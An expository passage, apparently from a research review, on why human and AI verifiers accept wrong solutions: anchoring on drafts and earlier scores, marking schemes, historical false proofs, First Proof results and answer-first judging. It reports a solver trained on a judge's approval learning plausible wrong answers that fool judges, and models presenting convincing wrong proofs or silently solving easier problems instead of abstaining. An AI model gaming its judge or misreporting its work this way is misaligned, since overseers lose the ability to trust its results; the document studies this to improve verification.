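Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the wrong draft is (6 + 4 + 2) × 3, which equals 36. Two correct solutions are (6 + 4 − 2) × 3 and 6 × 4 × (3 − 2). Each expression can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and an operation wherever two branches meet. The *tree edit distance* between two expressions is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change adds, removes or relabels one point. Turning the draft into the first solution takes one change, from a plus to a minus, while turning it into the second takes several.

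Cheng and colleagues compared solutions that models wrote after reading a wrong draft with solutions the same models wrote without seeing it, measuring how far each was from the draft. Solutions written after reading the draft were closer to it. This held even when the draft was labeled wrong, and generally held when the model itself had called it wrong. It also held after the researchers deleted the line allowing models to reuse good ideas from the draft, so the models were not merely following that instruction.

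The test shows that a draft influences which possibilities a model explores, even after the model has rejected the draft's conclusion. A solution close to the draft can still be correct, as the nearest one is in the example above. The effect is closer to framing than the one in the anchoring experiments with numbers. But a puzzle has no hidden cases or unstated assumptions, so the test cannot show whether a draft also influences which cases models think they need to consider.

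### Partial remedies for a misleading draft

The instructions already included a request to check the draft carefully, and removing it sometimes improved scores. On problems from a 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament, GPT-OSS-20B scored 20.5% when told to check the draft step by step, 42.3% when told only to solve the problem with the draft in view, and 58.6% without the draft. On GPQA, however, Nemotron-32B scored higher with the request (49.4%) than without it (39.4%).

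Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up the draft before using it. In the first, the model revised the draft and then solved the problem with the revised version in view. In the second, it sketched a strategy from the problem alone, then used that strategy to decide which parts of the draft to keep. Filtering was more dependable than revising. On GPQA, filtering raised Nemotron-32B's score from 39.4% to 68.5%, slightly above the 66.8% it scored working alone, while revising raised it only to 48.1%. Filtering probably worked better because the model planned its strategy before the draft could influence it. Both methods at least doubled the computation required, and neither restored solo performance in every case.

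They also trained GPT-OSS-20B on examples in which a model finds a mistake in a draft and starts again without referring to the draft. Its score on AIME 2024 after a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it scored without a draft. On AIME 2025, its score rose by only two points. The trained model was also worse at using correct drafts, which is a serious drawback if most drafts are correct.

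### Earlier scores and labels

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed LLM judges only an earlier verdict, without the argument that a draft would include. This happens in practice when a system revises a text several times and each new judge can see the previous score.

Eight models scored the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Each model scored every text with and without a note saying that the text was a revision and giving an earlier score. The researchers picked this earlier score at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.7 points on average, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's scores hardly changed.

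The size of the earlier score sometimes made little difference. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 gave the text an average of 5.0 without the note about an earlier score and about 4.4 with it. With the note, its score almost always began with a 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. GPT-4.1 seems to have reacted to being told that the text had failed before. In the wheel of fortune experiment, by contrast, a higher number produced a higher estimate.

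These scores were all low, so the experiment shows only that low scores make judges harsher. A second experiment is more useful for understanding false acceptance. It used messages from a company's compliance system, and people had labelled each message as compliant, drifting away from the rules, or prohibited. GPT-4.1 relabelled the 222 messages that an older AI classifier had mislabelled.

GPT-4.1 repeated the same mistake in 65.8% of cases when it did not see the earlier label and in 81.5% when it did. Seeing the wrong label made the error more likely, but roughly four in five of the repeated errors would probably have occurred anyway. A researcher who had run only the version with the label might have attributed all of them to anchoring. The proportion will differ for other tasks and models. The solver-strength experiments lack this comparison.

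Kapetanovic and colleagues also took 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly and attached a randomly chosen wrong label to each. No model had produced these labels by mistake, so a shared blind spot is a less likely explanation for agreement with them. With these labels attached, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the suggested wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages it had previously labelled correctly.

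A warning to ignore earlier verdicts prevented the drop in accuracy on this task. When GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5, the same warning did not reduce the effect of the earlier verdict, and asking for step-by-step analysis increased it. The researchers conclude that leaving out the earlier verdict is safest.

### Giving the judge a marking scheme

Persuasive wording can raise the score an LLM judge gives an answer even when the substance stays the same. If a judge relies on the solution to determine what needs proving, another possible remedy is to specify this separately, as teachers do with marking schemes.

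*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models as graders on 435 AI-written proofs for mathematics competition problems. Human experts had scored each proof from 0 to 7. Six AI models then scored the same proofs, either with no further material or with a correct solution, a marking scheme or both.

When given only the problem and the proof, all six models graded too generously. On average, o3 scored proofs 0.9 points above the experts, GPT-5 1.0 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.5 points, and DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o 2.6 points each. Providing a correct solution helped some models, but DeepSeek-R1's scores were still almost 2.5 points too high. With a marking scheme, its scores were only 0.4 points too high, and GPT-5 and o3 became slightly too strict.

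The scheme for one problem shows why this might work. It lists four things that a proof must establish, with points for each, and limits the score of any proof that stops after an early stage. It also gives no credit for merely stating a theorem or working through specific examples. A judge using the scheme has to look for each item and will notice if one is missing. A judge given a correct solution instead has the same information in principle, but must work out which parts are essential and may find it hard to compare the solution with a proof that takes another route.

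With the scheme, the judges also became better at ranking proofs from worst to best, which general strictness would not achieve. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the experts' ranking and 0 means none, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 0.10 to 0.45, while o3's rose much less, from 0.44 to 0.48. Telling the judges how strict to be could therefore explain only part of their improved agreement with the experts, who had used the same schemes.

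Better judging improved the selection of proofs when Ma and colleagues had different judges choose the best of 16 for each problem. An AI judge that only called proofs right or wrong chose proofs that averaged 2.5 points. Their best system, which used a marking scheme and a correct solution and combined several runs, chose proofs that averaged 4.1 points, close to the 4.6 points for proofs chosen by human experts.

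An AI model wrote the marking schemes from correct solutions that people had published, and the experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable. The verifier has no such solution for a problem that nobody else has solved, and a scheme based on the solver's own proof could leave out the same cases that the proof does.

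## Cases from mathematics of wrong proofs that were accepted

Mathematicians have accepted many wrong proofs, some of them for a decade or more. These cases often show which step the readers missed. They can't show how often wrong proofs are accepted, because errors that nobody has found aren't counted. They also can't show that framing caused readers to miss the errors, since nobody had the same readers attempt the problem without seeing the proof.

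### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem is the claim that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in the *American Journal of Mathematics* in 1879. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood showed that one step fails.

Kempe started from the fact that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. He removed such a region, assumed that four colours were enough for the rest, and then put it back. If its neighbours use only three colours, it can take the fourth, but if they use all four, part of the map needs recolouring to free one.

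To recolour, Kempe started from one neighbour, say a red one, and collected every region he could reach from it through red and green regions alone. Swapping red and green throughout this chain keeps the colouring valid, because any other region that borders it must be blue or yellow.

The proof's argument is correct for a restored region with four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order. If the red–green chain from the red neighbour does not reach the green one, swapping the chain's colours turns the red neighbour green and frees red. If it does, the chain and the restored region form a closed ring, with the blue neighbour on one side and the yellow neighbour on the other. The blue–yellow chain from the blue neighbour then cannot reach the yellow one, so swapping that chain's colours frees blue.

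The mistake is in the case of five neighbours. Suppose their colours, in order, are blue, red, blue, yellow and green.

1. If the red–yellow chain from the red neighbour fails to reach the yellow one, or the red–green chain fails to reach the green one, a single swap frees red. Otherwise there are two rings.
2. The red–yellow ring separates the second blue neighbour from the green one. Kempe therefore swapped blue and green in the chain from the second blue neighbour, which turns it green.
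3. The red–green ring separates the first blue neighbour from the yellow one. He therefore swapped blue and yellow in the chain from the first blue neighbour, which turns it yellow.
4. No neighbour is blue any more, so the restored region can be blue.

Steps 2 and 3 each work on their own. But the two rings can cross at a red region, and then the swap in step 2 may turn part of the red–green ring blue. The blue–yellow chain in step 3 can now run through this gap in the ring to the yellow neighbour, and step 3's swap turns that neighbour blue.

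Heawood published a map of 25 regions on which this happens. Four colours are enough for his map, so he had refuted the proof but not the theorem. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer.

William Story, an editor of the journal that published Kempe's paper, added a note after it that was meant to make the proof fully rigorous. He dealt with special cases that Kempe's counting formulae had left out, but did not question the colour swaps. A reader who tests the two swaps one at a time will approve both, and a diagram in which the rings don't cross makes the argument look complete.

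Story's failure to notice the mistake in Kempe's proof of the four color theorem resembles framing, but the problem was also very hard. Story might have made the same mistake himself if he had tried to prove the theorem alone. In 1880 Peter Guthrie Tait, who knew Kempe's proof, published a different one that turned out to have a gap of its own.

### Voevodsky's account of his own errors

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described two errors in his own published work in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014). The first was in a paper on the foundations of motivic cohomology, a branch of algebraic geometry. From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their research without noticing anything wrong. In 1999–2000 Voevodsky lectured on the subject while another mathematician, Pierre Deligne, took notes and checked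 every step. Voevodsky only then discovered that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. A weaker lemma was enough for the applications.

Voevodsky explained the long delay by writing that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it is hard to check and looks like arguments known to be correct, "is hardly ever checked in detail". This explanation combines three causes. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos measured the effect of the first, trust in the author, using famous names. The second is difficulty, which can cause any reader to miss an error. The third, resemblance to correct arguments, is closer to framing, because a familiar-looking step does not seem to need justifying. His explanation is plausible, but he offered it in hindsight and had no way to separate the three causes.

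The second error lasted longer. Around 1990, Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a result about higher-dimensional algebraic structures. In 1998 Carlos Simpson published an argument that the result could not be true, but he did not identify the faulty step in their proof. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky believed the result until 2013. He blamed the delay partly on reputation, since other researchers stopped using the result but nobody challenged him or Kapranov.

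Heawood's map refuted a particular step in Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, so there was little to argue about. Simpson's counterexample to a result by Kapranov and Voevodsky didn't identify a faulty step, which left open whether the mistake was in their proof or in the counterexample. The experience led Voevodsky to work on proofs that a computer can check.

### First Proof

In *First Proof*, eleven mathematicians posed ten research questions that they had answered but not published (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). They released the questions on 5 February 2026 and their solutions on 13 February. The experiment produced many AI-written proofs for experts to check.

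OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems the next day. Its chief scientist said six had a high chance of being correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed only five. The company had initially believed its proof for Problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and "further community analysis". It did not say who found the error or which step was wrong.

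The organisers' commentary is more specific, but it concerns proofs from their own tests of ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. Problem 2 asks whether a single function W works for every member of a certain family. Paul Nelson, who set it, reports that in some attempts the model chose a different W for each member. That version has a well-known solution, and the model did not always mention that it had solved an easier problem. A verifier who checked only the reasoning could approve a correct proof of the easier result without noticing that it did not answer Problem 2.

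In the best attempt, ChatGPT chose a suitable W but then used a strategy that Nelson knew could not work even in the simplest case. He looked for the first line that claimed more than is generally true and found an existence result that ChatGPT had called "standard" but that never holds.

Two other organisers had reason to expect an error before they found it. For Problem 7, Shmuel Weinberger cites earlier work showing that any proof of the type the models tried must fail. The false step was a lemma about maps that move every point, and shifting the whole number line is a simple counterexample. For Problem 8, which asks whether a surface made of flat faces can be smoothed in a particular way, Mohammed Abouzaid saw that the models had smoothed the corners and edges separately without discussing whether the pieces fit together. He still had to read one of the proofs carefully to find the faulty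 line. That line assumed that the areas around the edges and corners could be kept apart, although each edge ends at a corner.

These mathematicians had already solved the problems, an advantage few verifiers have. There is also no sign that they accepted the faulty proofs at first, so their accounts are better evidence of how experts find errors than of why experts miss them.

Google DeepMind recorded its mistaken acceptances more fully. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Aletheia, the company's mathematics agent. Before the deadline, all three experts judged one version's proof for Problem 8 correct after "quick appraisals". Looking more closely, one expert found it "sketchy in some important places", with gaps that were arguably errors, and the team changed its verdict to inadequate. Reviewers thought the weakest part was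 the step that extended the smoothing from the corners along the edges, which is also where Abouzaid had found trouble. As in Kempe's proof, the difficulty was in combining pieces that looked sound separately.

Whether that proof counts as wrong depends partly on the standard used to judge it. Five of seven mathematicians accepted the other version's proof for the same problem, and two considered it incomplete. Feng and colleagues concluded that all seven essentially agreed about the mathematics but differed over how much detail a publishable proof needs.

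One version's proof for Problem 7 contained a less ambiguous error. It used a rule about Euler characteristics, numbers that describe the shape of a space, without establishing the finiteness conditions that the rule requires. Before any human read the proof, Gemini 3 Deep Think had checked it under instructions to analyse the problem independently, verify the solution line by line and look for unstated assumptions. It rated the proof "fixable", a label for proofs whose core approach is sound, and rewrote it. The human reviewers rejected the rewritten version.

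*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes this error as "highly concealed" and notes that counterexamples are hard to find online. In three runs, the paper's own AI checker failed to validate the other version's correct proof for Problem 7. Before examining that proof closely, DeepMind's team had also guessed that it was wrong.

### Models that rarely admit defeat

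Verifiers would have fewer errors to catch if models abstained on problems they could not solve. For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians write research-level problems and grade the proofs that AI models produced. The models almost never abstained, and presented convincing but incorrect proofs when they were stuck. About 10% of their solutions showed a fundamental misunderstanding of a mathematical concept.

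The graders had written the problems, and Schmitt and colleagues did not measure how many other readers would find such wrong proofs convincing. Even expert graders often disagreed. When different graders scored the same answer from 0 to 3, they gave the same score 56% of the time and were within one point of each other 90% of the time.

Models can abstain from answering. ChatGPT replied to the First Proof organisers that it could not answer Problem 6, and Aletheia, which DeepMind designed to filter out its own failures, returned no solution for four of the ten problems. First Proof later scored abstaining above some wrong answers. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an incorrect proof in the October 2026 round could receive a negative score for correctness, while a blank submission received zero.

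### When a reference proof misleads the judge

Giving a verifier a trusted proof to compare against can introduce errors, although it should also make the verifier harder to fool. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* three times. An AI judge compared each proof with the one in Thomas Heath's English translation. A separate check then looked for geometric contradictions in proofs that the judge had passed as valid but different from Heath's.

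The two checks flagged 29 of the 1,395 proofs as wrong. Two experts confirmed 26 of these errors and overturned the other three, which all concerned Propositions 9 and 10 of Book IX. Proposition 9 is about sequences such as 1, 4, 16, 64, in which each number is the same multiple of the one before. If the number after 1 is a square, so are all the later numbers. Heath's proof also covers cubes, as in 1, 8, 64, 512. The judge decided that Claude's proofs were missing a case because they left out cubes, although the statement Claude had to prove mentioned only squares.

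(Heath's translation does include a second sentence about cubes in both propositions, which the study's version of the statements apparently lacked. The judge's objection would have been fair if Claude had received the full text.)

Here the judge rejected correct work because it had in effect used Heath's reference proof to decide what the question was, when it should have used the statement.

The judge also accepted wrong proofs. Of the 26 confirmed errors, 11 were found only by the geometry check, which looked for proofs whose steps seem sound individually but make contradictory assumptions about where points and lines lie. So the judge missed at least 42% of the known errors, even with Heath's proofs to compare against.

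Other errors may have gone unnoticed. The experts reviewed only 18 of the 371 proofs in the category of valid but different arguments, and found no errors. If one in ten of those proofs were wrong, a random sample of 18 would still contain no wrong proofs about 15% of the time. The study does not report a similar review of the proofs that the judge considered essentially the same as Heath's, which made up about two-thirds of the total.

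The experts' review was not blind either, since they were co-authors of the study and read the judge's analysis of each supposed error before deciding whether it was genuine. They overturned three of the judge's verdicts, but they may have agreed with it more often than they would have without reading its analysis.

### Errors that survived a dozen AI checks

Repeated checking can add little, as a case from late 2026 shows. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 55 years. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, checked an early draft in 12 independent rounds and found no error. OSVerify, a checking system in which one AI agent proposes possible errors and another decides which are real, then found an error that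 affected three places in the draft and suggested fixes for each.

OSVerify ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that lack of ability alone does not explain why the earlier checks failed, and that the method of checking also mattered. But Liu is an author of the proof and counts OSVerify among "our systems". The notes also describe cases where OSVerify succeeded, so they do not show how often it misses errors that other checkers catch.

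In a second case, GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture in representation theory, and Codex reviewed it. OSVerify found a major error, which GPT-6 Pro repaired. Three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no further errors, but OSVerify then found another one that invalidated the proof.

The number of errors found also depends on who checks and for how long. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts, about half of them unverified. Within days it had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised 14, together about 2% of the total. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints on prominent problems. Experts confirmed these mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, though the main conclusions survived revision. Neither figure is a reliable error rate, because the first reflects only a few days of reading and the second covers only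 11 papers.

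## Answering before reading the solution

A verifier that has already solved the problem can compare a candidate solution with its own. In the squaring example, a reader who has worked out that only x = 1 solves √(x + 3) = x + 1 will notice that the solution also lists −2, even if the algebra leading there reads smoothly. Forensic examiners follow the same principle when they record the features of a crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's.

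In an answer-first check, the verifier can still have the solution in view, whereas in blind solving it solves the problem without seeing the solution and accepts the solution only if the two final answers match. Chenyu Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* gives the argument for both procedures and tests them on AI models.

### How false acceptances inflate the pass rate

The pass-rate formula given earlier shows how much the false acceptance rate matters. Suppose a solver is right 20% of the time and the verifier accepts 97% of its correct answers.

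- If the verifier accepts 90% of the wrong answers, the pass rate is 0.20 × 0.97 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.914.
- If it accepts 1.2% of the wrong answers, the pass rate is 0.20 × 0.97 + 0.80 × 0.012 = 0.204.

Someone who saw only the verdicts would think the solver was right nine times in ten in the first case, and would estimate its accuracy almost exactly in the second.

Subtracting the solver's accuracy p from the pass rate gives the amount by which the verdicts overrate it:

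overrating = (1 − p) × (false acceptance rate) − p × (1 − correct acceptance rate)

The overrating can never exceed 1 − p, because only wrong answers can inflate the total. In Zhou's main experiment, this limit was 79 percentage points, and the verdicts overrated the trained solver by 73.5 points. On a related set of questions, with the model's reasoning switched on, the limit was 16.4 points and the overrating was 8.6.

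A very accurate solver therefore cannot appear much more accurate than it is. But this ceiling applies only to the average. It does not limit the chance that a particular error gets through, so it does not protect someone who relies on one of the solver's few wrong answers.

### A limit for verifiers that answer independently

Suppose a verifier works out its own answer without any influence from the candidate solution, and accepts only if the two answers match. It can then accept a wrong answer only by reaching the same wrong answer itself. This cannot happen more often than the verifier makes mistakes, so

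false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − (verifier's own solving accuracy)

where the accuracy is for the problems that the solver got wrong. Zhou's judge, Qwen3-4B, could solve about 93% of the problems, which gives a limit of 7%. The actual rate should usually be lower, because two wrong answers to the same problem often differ.

The limit also provides a test for anchoring. When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer independently, the judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers, about ten times the limit. So it cannot have been comparing the candidate with an answer it had worked out independently. Either the candidate influenced its calculation or it didn't do a real one. Staying below the limit doesn't rule out anchoring, especially if the verifier is a poor solver and the limit is high.

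Zhou also converts the excess over the limit, 0.649, into a minimum amount of information that must have passed from the candidate to the judge's own answer. The formula, 2 × 0.649², gives 0.84 natural units, or about 1.2 bits (one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question). This calculation assumes that the judge did work out an answer as instructed.

### Why adding judges may not help

Another possible safeguard is to accept an answer only if several judges all accept it. If three judges each accept half of the wrong answers, and do so independently, all three will accept only 12.5% of them.

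But judges that go by whether a candidate seems right will probably find the same answers plausible. Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible and the other half look odd, and each judge independently accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the odd ones. Each judge still accepts half of the wrong answers overall, but all three accept 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%, of them.

Zhou proves this more generally. If every judge becomes more likely to accept a wrong answer as it looks more plausible, and their verdicts are otherwise independent, then the panel accepts at least as many wrong answers as independent judges would. Training a solver on the panel's approval can make this worse, because the solver learns to produce plausible errors. If all the wrong answers in the example were plausible, the panel would accept 73% of them. Majority voting and any other rule under which an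 extra vote to accept never leads to a rejection have the same weakness.

The proof assumes that the judges share a single sense of plausibility. A panel can still catch a plausible error if one member has another reason to reject it, such as having solved the problem.

### Training a solver on a judge's approval

Zhou's main experiments used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with Qwen3-4B as both solver and judge. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou then paired answers the judge accepted with answers it rejected, and trained the model to prefer the accepted ones. As described earlier, this training raised the pass rate to 94% without improving accuracy.

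The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average and neatly laid out, with faulty arithmetic. To find out whether they exploited a quirk of one judge, Zhou showed them to other models that had played no part in the training. The table gives results from one of three training runs. (The B in a model's name stands for billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and is a rough measure of its size.)

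| Judge | False acceptance rate before training (%) | False acceptance rate after training (%) | Correct acceptance rate after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the trained solver's own judge) | 65.1 | 90.6 | 96.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 | 93.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 | 65.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 | 96.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 43.8 | 55.2 | 63.8 |

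Every judge accepted more of the wrong answers after the training, including Llama and Gemma, which come from different developers. The three-judge panel did barely better than Llama alone. If the judges had made their errors independently at the same individual rates, all three would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers, but the panel accepted 55%. That 55% was from the panel's best run, and its average over the three runs was 65%.

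When the solver was trained with the panel's approval as the reward, the panel's false acceptance rate still rose from 41% to 73%, and the rate for Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. The solver had apparently moved towards errors that many kinds of judge accept.

When Zhou repeated the training with Gemma-3-12B as solver and judge, however, the pass rate rose in only three of five runs, by 16 to 21 points.

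### Recomputing, answering first and solving blind

The ordinary judge also had instructions to solve the problem independently, but it still accepted 91% of the wrong answers after training. With the stronger instruction to recompute, the rate was still about ten times the limit for an independent judge. Having the judge answer before reading the solution reduced the rate to 1.2%, well below the limit.

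According to Zhou's appendix, the judge also received the solver's written reasoning, so this result covers more than anchoring on a bare answer. The reasoning did little harm once the judge had committed to an answer.

However, the answer-first setup changed both the order and the judge's freedom to decide, because the judge could accept a solution only if the two answers matched. If free to choose, a judge that had written 18 might read a good argument for 16 and decide that the solver is right.

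Some of the improvement may also come from giving the judge room to calculate. The ordinary judge had to return two scores and an explanation in at most 256 tokens, which leaves little room for a calculation. In the experiments with Gemma, the blind solver had 2,048 tokens and its reasoning switched on. A fairer comparison would give both judges the same token limit and reasoning setting, and the same rule for accepting a solution.

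Blind solving performed about as well as answering first, so hiding the solution added little on these problems once the judge had to commit to its own answer. On the full set of 1,319 test questions, Qwen3-4B accepted 97% of the correct answers and about 1% of the wrong ones, both before and after the solver's training. Answering first also worked for Llama-3.1-8B, which accepted 3.5% of the wrong answers.

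Zhou then used blind solving as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so the solver did not learn to produce more convincing errors. It did not become more accurate either. Even rewarding exact matches with the reference answer raised accuracy by only about three points, so this kind of training may not have been able to improve accuracy much here.

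These are small models solving school problems. The procedure also needs final answers that are easy to compare, so it can't be used on proofs. And a verifier that checks only whether the answers match will accept a solution that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning.

### Code, where answers do not match exactly

Answering first is harder to apply to code because two correct programs can look completely different. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then had various judges choose the best program for each. The judges did not see the tests that determined whether a program was correct. In the answer-first version, the judge sketched its own algorithm before scoring the programs.

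When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs without answering first, only 29% of the programs it chose were correct, and its pass rate for them was 59 points too high. Answering first increased this error to 64 points. For the larger Qwen3-8B, answering first reduced the error from 38 points to 23. The smaller model's own solutions were mostly wrong, so comparing other programs with them was not much use.

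Zhou concludes that answering first helps every judge except the smallest. The evidence for this is limited, because the reported results compare answering first with ordinary judging only for the 1.7B and 8B models. The 4B and 14B judges overrated the programs by 31 and 23 points when they answered first, but there are no figures for them under ordinary judging. Even the 8B judge kept more than half of its overrating when it answered first.

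*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested the procedure with more capable models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs for four small tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them using the recommended settings of a popular evaluation tool. In each of 12 rounds, Sonnet wrote eight programs, and the two with the highest scores became the starting point for the next round. Half of each score came from the judge and half from a set of tests, so selection could favor programs that passed those tests. Hidden tests measured whether the programs were correct.

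One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch, such as (1, 2) and (2, 3), which become (1, 3). The winning program also merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), which do not touch. Opus found the line that caused this, described what it did and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs received high scores but failed the hidden tests. When Opus wrote its own program first, none did in either run.

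On another task, which involved reading durations written as text, answering first made things worse. The number of programs that scored highly but failed the hidden tests rose from 37 to 50 in one run and from 41 to 75 in the other. Opus's own program accepted badly formed durations it should have rejected, so programs with the same flaw matched its outputs. In one run, the programs ended up with exactly the same score on the hidden tests as Opus's. The remaining two tasks were too easy to be informative, since Sonnet solved them from the start.

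Gozel recommends first testing whether the judge can solve the task, which cost only pennies here. Opus failed the durations task in all three attempts, so the test would have given a useful warning. But Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, yet answering first worked perfectly there. Luck may have helped, because the program Opus wrote before scoring was correct.

The smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task three times out of three. When it judged programs for that task in the ordinary way, only 4 of 96 scored highly despite failing the hidden tests. A model's general ability is therefore not enough to predict how well it will judge solutions to a particular task.

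Answering first seems to be rare in practice. Gozel examined the default judge settings in eight widely used evaluation frameworks, and none of the 24 relevant ones required it. Nine told the judge to work through the problem step by step with the solution already in view, much like Zhou's instruction to recompute. (Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, so has a commercial interest in finding such faults.)

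### When the verifier is the weaker party

The limit on false acceptance is useful only if the verifier is good at solving the problems. For a verifier that solves 30% of them, the limit is 70%, which rules out very little. A weak verifier checking a strong solver is likely to have a similarly high limit.

In Zhou's main experiment, the verifier was much stronger than the solver. With its reasoning switched off, the solver was right about 20% of the time, while the verifier could solve 93% of the problems. Most of the solver's mistakes were therefore on problems the verifier could solve. A strong solver's mistakes are more likely to be on hard problems, where a weaker verifier may do far worse than its average suggests.

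A weak verifier that accepts only answers that match its own will also reject a lot of correct work, because it can accept a correct solution only when it has solved the problem itself. A verifier that solves 30% of the problems will reject correct solutions to the other 70%.

How reliable the verifier's acceptances are depends on how often it makes the same mistake as the solver. Suppose the solver is right on 90 of 100 problems, and the verifier has a 30% chance of solving each one. The verifier will accept 27 of the 90 correct solutions on average.

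- If the verifier's wrong answer matches the solver's one time in ten, it will accept 0.7 of the 10 wrong solutions. About 97% of the accepted solutions are then correct.
- If their wrong answers match half the time, it will accept 3.5 wrong solutions. About 89% of the accepted solutions are then correct, slightly less than with no check at all.

If a solution's answer matches the one a weak verifier reached independently, the match can be good evidence when there are many ways to be wrong, as in a long calculation, but it is poor evidence when a problem has a trap that leads most people to the same mistake. For example, anyone who solves √(x + 3) = x + 1 by squaring both sides and forgets to check the results in the original equation will get 1 and −2, though −2 is not a solution. Two people who do this separately will confirm each other's error. On a question with only two possible answers,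 two wrong answers always match.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a judge relies on its own answer to a problem it cannot solve. Human annotators graded 1,200 AI responses to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. AI judges then graded the same responses with no reference answer, with an answer they wrote themselves, or with one written or corrected by a person.

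On questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its agreement score with the annotators was 0.21 without a reference answer, 0.24 with its own answer and 0.67 with the human one, so its own answer barely helped. On questions it had answered correctly, the scores were closer together, at 0.46, 0.52 and 0.59.

Krumdick and colleagues also found that Qwen 2.5 7B, a much weaker judge than GPT-4o, agreed with the annotators more when given good human-written references than GPT-4o did when given AI-written ones. So a trustworthy reference answer can make up for a judge's lack of ability. But when a solver works on problems that nobody else has solved, the verifier has no such answer to use.

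### People who judge before seeing an AI's advice

Researchers have tried similar procedures with people, mostly to stop them from relying too much on AI advice. The participants judged images or medical cases rather than checking worked solutions, but the trials show how committing to an answer changes the way people use the advice they then receive.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online participants photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested a replacement, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. Its advice was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, the list left out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. These errors resemble a solution that omits a case, since everything the AI did say could look reasonable.

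Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. These three designs were meant to make them think first. The table shows how often participants correctly identified the ingredient to remove.

| Condition | All questions (%) | Questions where the AI was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 42 | 49 |
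| Advice shown immediately | 56 | 8 |
| Designs that encouraged thinking first | 57 | 27 |

The last column is unusually direct evidence that people can miss errors they would have avoided alone. People without advice got about half of these questions right, and people who saw the wrong advice immediately got 8% right. People did better with the other designs, but still much worse than with no advice.

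These designs did not improve the overall score. Since people did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right. People also found the designs more complex. The benefit was greater for those who said they enjoyed mental effort. This is a problem if the people the designs help least are also the most likely to accept advice without thinking.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three designs and reported their results together, so the experiment cannot show that deciding first was what helped. Slowing people down might have been enough. In another setting, three interventions of this general kind did not reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, according to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026).

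Experts may react differently, since they have more reason to trust their own first judgement. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI system's findings along with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings and could then revise it.

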